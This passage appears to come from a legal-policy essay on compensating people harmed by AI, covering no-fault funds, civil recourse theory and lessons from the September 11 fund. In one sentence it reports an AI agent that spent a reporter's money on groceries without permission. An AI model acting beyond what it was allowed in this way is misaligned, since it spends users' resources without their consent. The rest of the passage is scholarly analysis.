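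*Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) proposes a narrower, state-backed scheme modeled on vaccine injury compensation programs. It would cover harm from regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators relax some of the usual rules so that companies can test products under supervision. The case for public money is strongest here because a government that relaxes its rules for a test helps create the risk. Public money would also spare small companies from paying for harm that even a careful test can cause. Tran leaves open whether the scheme would replace lawsuits and how companies and taxpayers would share the cost.

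In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), the "net" is no-fault compensation for harm by AI agents, the "stick" is liability, and the "carrot" is immunity for companies that accept audits. Haykel, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, acknowledges that nobody has enough data on AI injuries to set the levies, that safe companies might stay out, and that a company may become less careful if it knows a fund will pay. He suggests a federal incident reporting program to collect the data, and small trials in areas such as financial services. One trial could cover unauthorized purchases above a minimum amount. The minimum would probably exclude one of his own examples, an OpenAI agent that spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on groceries without permission, but it makes sense because administering such a claim would cost more than paying it.

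*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) considers AI injuries that cross borders, where someone in a country with weak courts may have no realistic way to claim against a developer in California. International vaccine compensation schemes paid people in such countries during the pandemic, and the nuclear conventions show how insurers and governments can share a large loss. But the paper deliberately proposes no specific design. A nuclear plant has one obvious operator, while an AI product may combine a large developer's model with software from a start-up that couldn't pay for a serious accident. Government backing could also leave taxpayers with the losses while companies kept the profits. Tran notes that few scholars want the state to pay for everything unless it is closely involved in creating the risk or benefits from it.

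### A crash, a false accusation and a post

A fund would work best for a crash. Suppose a driverless taxi hits a cyclist and sprains her wrist, costing her $4,000. The EU fund could pay her without anyone studying the car's software. The state-backed scheme would pay only if the taxi was in a sandbox trial. Haykel's approach could cover her if its schedule of injuries included crashes. Under a nuclear-style arrangement, she would claim from the taxi's operator. But under Britain's rule that the insurer pays first, she will be paid in much the same way without a new fund.

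A false fraud accusation is harder for a compensation fund to cover. In the robodebt example, Centrelink billed a man A$5,850 that he didn't owe. The EU's high-risk list includes software that decides who gets public benefits, but the proposed fund would pay him only if the accusation made him physically or mentally ill. Haykel mentions automated administrative systems as a possible area for a trial scheme, which could come closer to covering the man's loss.

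An agency that wrongly accuses people of fraud knows whom it accused and how much it took, so it could correct their records and repay them without an application. A compensation fund would be useful mainly for harms that repayment doesn't cover, such as months of distress. Michigan's reviews of its fraud software imply that the system and its staff wrongly accused about 34,000 people. Paying each of them $2,000 would have cost $68 million, more than three times the $20 million settlement that only about 3,000 people shared. The state would have to provide the money, so a levy to finance the fund would do little to deter the officials responsible.

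Compensation funds work least well for harm caused by posts that software wrongly promotes. The EU's high-risk list doesn't include software that recommends posts, so the 2024 design wouldn't pay the family of Meareg Amare, an Ethiopian professor who was killed three weeks after Facebook posts gave his address. Even if a fund covered such deaths, his son would have to show that the software brought the posts to the killers' attention.

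A fund could presume this, much as the vaccine program's table does. For instance, it could pay if a platform left up a reported post that gave a person's address and urged violence, and an attack followed within 30 days. That rule would fit the Amare case, and the fund could afford a few such claims. But the Rohingya say that years of hateful posts helped cause attacks on whole villages, which the rule would not cover. If more than 700,000 refugees shared the $100 million that the example fund pays out in a year, each would get about $140.

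### Injuries from very different products

A vaccine fund can count doses and list the injuries that each vaccine is known to cause. "AI" covers driverless taxis, tenant-screening scores, diagnostic tools and chatbots, which have little in common except how they are built. A single fund for all of them would probably charge some developers far too much and others far too little. Separate funds for narrow fields seem more practical. A taxi company could pay per mile and a tenant-screening company per applicant. People's compensation would then depend on which fund, if any, covered their injury, as it did for people injured by a COVID-19 vaccine instead of a flu vaccine.

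### Cause without fault

Most funds pay only if the product more likely than not caused the injury. This works badly for biased software. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 60 of every 100 older applicants, when a fair one would reject 50. The bias caused ten of the 60 rejections, but nobody can tell which ten. Each rejected applicant has only a one-in-six chance of being among them, so none would qualify. A fund could instead pay each of the 60 a sixth of the loss from a wrongful rejection. If that loss was $50,000, each would get about $8,300, and the developer would pay $500,000 in total, which equals the loss the bias caused. The ten would get too little and the other 50 would be paid for a loss they didn't have, but this still seems better than paying nobody.

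Removing the need to prove fault doesn't always make it easier to decide what caused an injury. If a surgical robot cuts an artery, the cause is clear. If diagnostic software misses a tumor, it has harmed the patient only in comparison with what a better system or a good doctor would have found. To decide the claim, the fund has to determine how good the software should have been, which brings back much of the argument over fault.

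### Whether companies would become less careful

Evidence from car insurance is mixed on whether no-fault compensation makes people less careful. Twelve US states have no-fault car insurance, which pays people's medical bills whoever caused the crash and limits lawsuits over minor injuries. Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001), in *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, found more fatal crashes in states with such laws. Loughran (2001), in a study for RAND, found no significant effect. Drivers also risk being injured themselves, which a software company doesn't, so a fund may weaken a company's caution more than a driver's.

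The safest approach is probably to let the fund sue careless companies to recover what it has paid out, combining many small claims into one as Britain's car insurers can. Injured people would be paid without waiting for the outcome. The fund would need lawyers and engineers willing to challenge a big developer, and enough independence to sue a company that pays its levy.

### People who never apply

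Injured people may not apply for compensation even when applying is free. *Claiming Behaviour in a No-Fault System of Medical Injury* (Bismark et al., 2006) compared New Zealand hospital patients who had claimed for medical injuries with injured patients who hadn't. Elderly, Māori, Pacific and poorer patients were less likely to claim, although they didn't need a lawyer. The patients were in the hospital in 1998, when the rules were stricter, so the findings may not apply to the scheme today.

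Someone who doesn't know that software hurt her is even less likely to apply. In New Zealand, doctors can file claims because patients come to them with broken bones, but the man who lost a flat because of a faulty score has no one who would see the harm and file for him. The screening company is most likely to discover the mistake, but under a levy based on claims, it would pay more if it told him. A fund could reach him only if the company had to give it a list of the people it misjudged. The fund could then send each of them a fixed payment without waiting for an application.

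## Whether a fine or a payment can replace a person's own claim

Suppose a scoring program confuses a man with a stranger, and he loses a flat as a result. A fund finds him and sends him $5,000, and a regulator fines the screening company $1 million. He has been paid and the company has a reason to fix its program, although he never sued anybody. Whether he is still owed something depends on what a tort claim is for.

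### The argument for a claim of one's own

John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, two American law professors, would probably say that he is. They call their view civil recourse theory. Its main principle, which *Morality and Institutional Detail in the Law of Torts* (2021) quotes, is that a person whose right someone has violated "is entitled to enlist the state's aid" against the violator. Oberdiek (2020) explains the argument in a review of their book, *Recognizing Wrongs*. It runs roughly like this:

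1. A tort is a wrong to a particular person. A careless driver who hits a cyclist has wronged her in a way that he hasn't wronged anyone else.
2. Without a state, she could respond herself, by taking what he owes her or by taking revenge.
3. The state forbids that.
4. Nobody has good reason to accept such a ban unless the state offers another way to hold the wrongdoer to account.
5. The state therefore owes her the power to bring him before a court and make him answer to her.

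The cyclist decides whether to use this power. Zipursky (2003), in *Civil Recourse, Not Corrective Justice*, stresses that courts impose liability only when an injured person demands it. He argues against corrective justice theory, which holds that a wrongdoer owes repair from the moment of the injury, whether or not anyone asks. On Zipursky's account, if a company wrongs 100 people and 20 of them sue, it has no legal duty yet to pay the other 80.

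A fine can't replace a person's power to bring their own claim, because the regulator decides whether to bring the case and what the company must admit. Cruise paid its fines for misleading officials, so only the injured woman's own claim held the company responsible for its car dragging her. A payment from a fund also falls short, since the wrongdoer may never have to explain anything to the person it hurt.

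### A power that exists only on paper

Goldberg and Zipursky promise recourse to "individuals who are able to prove" the wrong, in a sentence that Anthony Sebok quotes in the *Florida State University Law Review*, Volume 39, Number 1. On a strict reading, the state would only have to keep the courts open to people who already have the evidence.

But the fourth premise is about what people get for giving up force. The woman who took an overdose because a pharmacy's AI misread her prescription gave up as much as anyone else, and in return she got a claim that no lawyer would take. She has nearly as much reason to complain as if a statute had barred her from suing. The theory supports cheaper courts and orders to hand over evidence, but it doesn't settle how much the state must spend to help her, and no state could pay for a full trial over every $30,000 injury.

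The rejected tenant is harder for the theory to explain. He doesn't know that anyone wronged him, so the ban on revenge took away nothing he could have used. If the state owes people a court only in return for giving up force, it seems to owe him nothing, and a company could escape the bargain by hiding what it did. The best reply is probably that people have to judge the bargain before they know how they will be injured, and few would accept one that protected them only from injuries they could detect.

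Unused claims also affect which wrongs the law recognizes. Goldberg and Zipursky think judges start with familiar wrongs and extend the list when claimants press them to. Oberdiek objects that this leaves the duties poorly justified, because it relies on whatever people already accept. AI adds a practical problem, because people haven't settled what a screening company owes a stranger, and judges won't get the chance to decide if rejected tenants never sue.

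### People who were injured but not wronged

Suppose a child runs out between parked cars and a robotaxi brakes as hard as any car could, but still hits her and breaks her leg. Nobody has mistreated her, so under civil recourse theory she has no wrong to redress, although she needs as much help as a child hit by a badly designed car. The state may decide to help her for the same reasons it helps sick children, but it doesn't owe her a way to sue someone.

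This makes strict liability awkward for the theory. Goldberg and Zipursky reply that most strict liability still involves a wrong, because the law can set a standard that even people who try hard will sometimes fail to meet. They concede that they probably can't explain cases like *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which English judges held a mill owner liable when his reservoir flooded a neighbor's mine, though he hadn't been careless himself. Gabriel Weil's proposal to make AI developers pay even when they took reasonable care looks similar to *Rylands*. The best defense of it is that it would deter harm, which a well-enforced fine could also do.

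### Atiyah and the damages lottery

In his 1997 book *The Damages Lottery*, the English legal scholar Patrick Atiyah called the system of damages for personal injury a lottery. Two cyclists might suffer the same injury, the first when a taxi with faulty software hits her and the second when he slips on a patch of ice. They have the same hospital bills and miss the same months of work, but the first might receive $40,000 and the second nothing.

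The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* traces the alternative to a person's own claim back to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. Each person would carry insurance that paid according to how serious her injury was, whoever caused it. Compensation would depend more on need, and not on her luck in finding a wrongdoer who could pay.

This would help many people who can't sue. A patient who never learned that software had chosen her drug would still be covered for the treatment she needed. It could also save a lot of money. The fund that Congress created after the September 11 attacks wasn't Atiyah's scheme, but it didn't have to decide who was at fault. It spent $87 million on administration to pay out about $7 billion, according to Hadfield (2005), in *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund*. That is a little over one cent per dollar, not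 counting work that the fund's head and his office did for free. (The fund was something of a lottery too, since Congress had offered nothing comparable to families after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing.)

Atiyah's position is hardest to defend for someone like the 11-year-old girl whom Rite Aid employees searched because of a false match by facial recognition software. She had no hospital bills or lost wages, so a scheme based on need would give her little or nothing. Even if it paid her generously, it would be compensating her for bad luck, as if she had slipped on ice, when people had chosen to use the software and to trust it.

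The public may not want awards to be based on need. Deborah Hensler studied comments on the September 11 fund's rules and found that families and the general public both preferred awards based on economic loss. Heaton, Waggoner and Morikawa, in *Victim Compensation Funds and Tort Litigation Following Incidents of Mass Violence*, add that those who received less felt slighted.

### The claim as a means to an end

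Economists usually treat a claim as a way to deter harm and compensate people. If a fine and an insurance payment do both, economists see no further loss. Suppose a bank's software overcharges 200,000 customers by $10 each. Hardly any of them want to confront the bank in court, so a regulator that orders $2 million in refunds and adds a fine large enough to deter the bank has done everything most of them would ask for.

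Goldberg and Zipursky object that deterrence can't explain why tort law gives victims, and almost nobody else, the power to sue. Economists reasonably answer that victims usually know about the injury and have a reason to act. When victims don't know, as with the tenant, the same reasoning favors giving that power to an official.

There are still practical reasons to keep private claims. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, defends using ordinary tort law for AI partly because regulators enforce selectively and big companies can influence them. An injured person with her own claim doesn't have to persuade an elected attorney general to act. Dagan and Dorfman (2020), in *From Civil Recourse to Class Action*, think such claims can be a means to justice and are sometimes valuable in themselves.

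The economic view works less well for a schoolteacher whom a chatbot falsely describes as a child abuser. The developer might pay the right fine, and an insurer might cover his lost salary. An economist could also count his shame as a loss and increase the payment, but paying him more would not show his neighbors that the accusation was false.

American courts have mostly judged substitutes for lawsuits by the money they provide. In *Duke Power* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a $560 million limit on liability for a nuclear accident, partly because the law offered a reasonable substitute for what victims might have recovered by suing. Hadfield complains that courts seldom ask whether the wrongdoer pays, or whether an injured person can still make the wrongdoer explain its actions.

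### What September 11 families felt they gave up

Gillian Hadfield, then a law professor at the University of Southern California, studied people who had to choose between a lawsuit and a payment from the September 11 fund. Congress created the fund within two weeks of the attacks, mainly to protect the airlines. Families could take money from the Treasury if they gave up nearly all their claims for damages. They also gave up a jury and any appeal, according to FindLaw.

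The waiver covered companies that had nothing to do with air travel. Some firefighters' families had sued Motorola over radios that failed to transmit the order to leave the towers. A court held that they had lost those claims by applying to the fund.

After the September 11 attacks, suing was unattractive because Congress had limited the airlines' liability to their insurance coverage and many lawyers refused to take cases. About 97 percent of eligible families of the dead chose the Victim Compensation Fund, which paid them $2 million on average.

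For *Framing the Choice Between Cash and the Courthouse* (2008), Hadfield surveyed or interviewed more than 150 people injured in the September 11 attacks and relatives of victims. The sample wasn't random, since she found some participants through others, and it included only 10 of the roughly 100 people who sued. Craig's *Choosing Cash or the Courthouse* (2008) reports that only a quarter of those surveyed thought the terrorists bore more than half the responsibility. Many also blamed airport security firms and intelligence agencies.

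Most who took the money did so mainly to avoid the distress of a lawsuit. But more than half found the decision hard, and nearly half of all claims arrived in the last month of a two-year window. They felt they had given up the chance to find out what happened and make it public, to have someone declare who was responsible, and to help fix what had gone wrong. "We got money because they didn't want us to sue," one said. Elizabeth Alderman, whose son died, told Marketplace in *Victims fund can't match loss* (2006) that there had been disagreement over whether to apply because she wanted accountability.

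A quarter of those who chose the fund were unsure they had made the right choice, and 10 percent regretted it. In a second survey that Heaton and colleagues describe, 29 percent were unsure and 7 percent regretted it. In both surveys, about two thirds seem to have been content with the choice, however hard they had found it.

It's also doubtful that suing would have given families what they wanted. All but six of the lawsuits had settled by March 2008, and the last one over a death settled in 2011, so no jury decided whether an airline was to blame. The national commission on the attacks covered airport screening and the firefighters' radios, and a federal agency spent three years studying the towers' collapse. *Choice Between Cash and the Courthouse* (Silsby, 2008) therefore seems too harsh in saying that the official investigation left out fire codes, faulty radios and airport security.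 Still, families couldn't question witnesses under oath in either inquiry, as their lawyers could have done in a lawsuit.

Heaton and colleagues tested a less extreme case. They asked 1,558 American adults to imagine that a gunman had injured a friend or relative at a concert, and randomly varied the loss and the payment. When the loss was $5,000, 85 percent said they would advise suing if there was no fund, and 52 percent still would if a fund had already paid the full amount. Some wanted to hold somebody accountable, while others worried about future costs. The payment also didn't cover pain and suffering, so many may have thought the victim deserved more money. People also don't always do what they predict in a survey.

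### What a fund or a fine could add

The September 11 fund offered hearings, which were held for 69 percent of death claims and rarely lasted more than two hours. In a survey of 71 claimants, *Perceptions of Procedural and Distributive Justice* found that people were reasonably satisfied with how impartial and respectful the fund's representatives were, but less satisfied with how the fund divided the money. A hearing can also hurt, because a grieving relative may have to argue about how much a death was worth.

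Airlines didn't have to attend the September 11 compensation fund's hearings, so a widow could describe her husband to an official but couldn't ask the airline how the hijackers got through security. Requiring the company responsible for a harm to attend would come much closer to civil recourse, but it would be expensive when software injures many people. A two-hour hearing for each of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts under Australia's Robodebt scheme would occupy about 500 officials for a year. A fund could make hearings optional or let a few people speak for many.

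Findings of fact cost less per person, because one investigation can serve everybody. The robodebt Royal Commission uncovered evidence that the first class action had missed. Regulators often give up such findings by letting a company pay without admitting anything. They could insist on a signed statement of facts, as American prosecutors often do. For someone falsely accused of fraud by software, a public finding that the accusation was false may be worth more than a small payment.

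Some people mainly want an apology. Heaton and colleagues cite Tamara Relis's study of medical malpractice claimants, one of whom said the family had sued because nobody apologized for a mother's fall in a hospital. Lawyers often advise against apologizing in case a court treats the apology as a confession. Ontario has barred its courts from treating apologies that way since 2009. Apologies there are easier to give because they carry less legal risk, but they may be less convincing for the same reason. In 2020 Scott Morrison, then Australia's prime minister, apologized for "any hurt or harm" from robodebt. The Royal Commission's findings about his own part came three years later, and it would have been harder to keep an apology vague after that.

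Hadfield would let people take the money and keep the right to sue. A court could subtract the payment from any damages so that nobody would be paid twice. Companies would probably contribute less to a fund that didn't end the claims against them. But the imaginary fund in the concert experiment didn't require a waiver, and it still made people less inclined to sue. When taxpayers provide the money, it's hard to see why accepting it should protect Motorola. Hadfield also proposes a simpler forum that keeps the essential powers of a lawsuit, which might suit the $30,000 overdose claim better than a full trial.

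### People who can't take part

| Addition | Someone who died without relatives | A young child | Someone nobody can trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Only if an official can start one | Through a guardian | No |
| Findings of fact | Can establish how he died | Can support a later claim | Can lead to corrected records |
| Apology | Nobody to receive it | May matter when she is older | Only if it is public |
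| Kept right to sue | Usually nobody to use it | Yes, if the evidence survives | Only if she learns of it in time |

England already holds inquests, which don't depend on anyone bringing a claim. A coroner must investigate a death that seems violent or unnatural, even if the dead person had no family. The coroner can't award damages or decide who is liable, but can warn a company about the risk of future deaths, and the company has 56 days to respond. An inquest could establish how an insulin pump killed a retired widower in his sleep. But his death might look natural, so somebody would first have to suspect the pump.

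Children benefit most from keeping the right to sue, because their parents might otherwise sign away their claims before they can read. English law generally gives a child until she turns 21 to sue over an injury. A six-year-old hurt in 2026 would have until 2041, by which time the developer might have deleted its records or gone out of business. The right is worth little unless the developer has to preserve the evidence and carry insurance.

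Some people can't claim compensation even when they know it is available. Kenneth Feinberg, who ran the September 11 fund, said that about ten families neither applied nor sued because grief had paralyzed them. An official could have filed claims for these families to keep them eligible and let them decide later whether to accept the award.

Civil recourse theory allows a representative to act for a child or a grieving widow, because the wrongdoer still has someone to answer to. If a retired widower died and left nobody behind, a fine does not take away a claim he could still use. A tenant nobody can trace may turn up years later, so neither a fine nor an unclaimed payment should end his right to sue.
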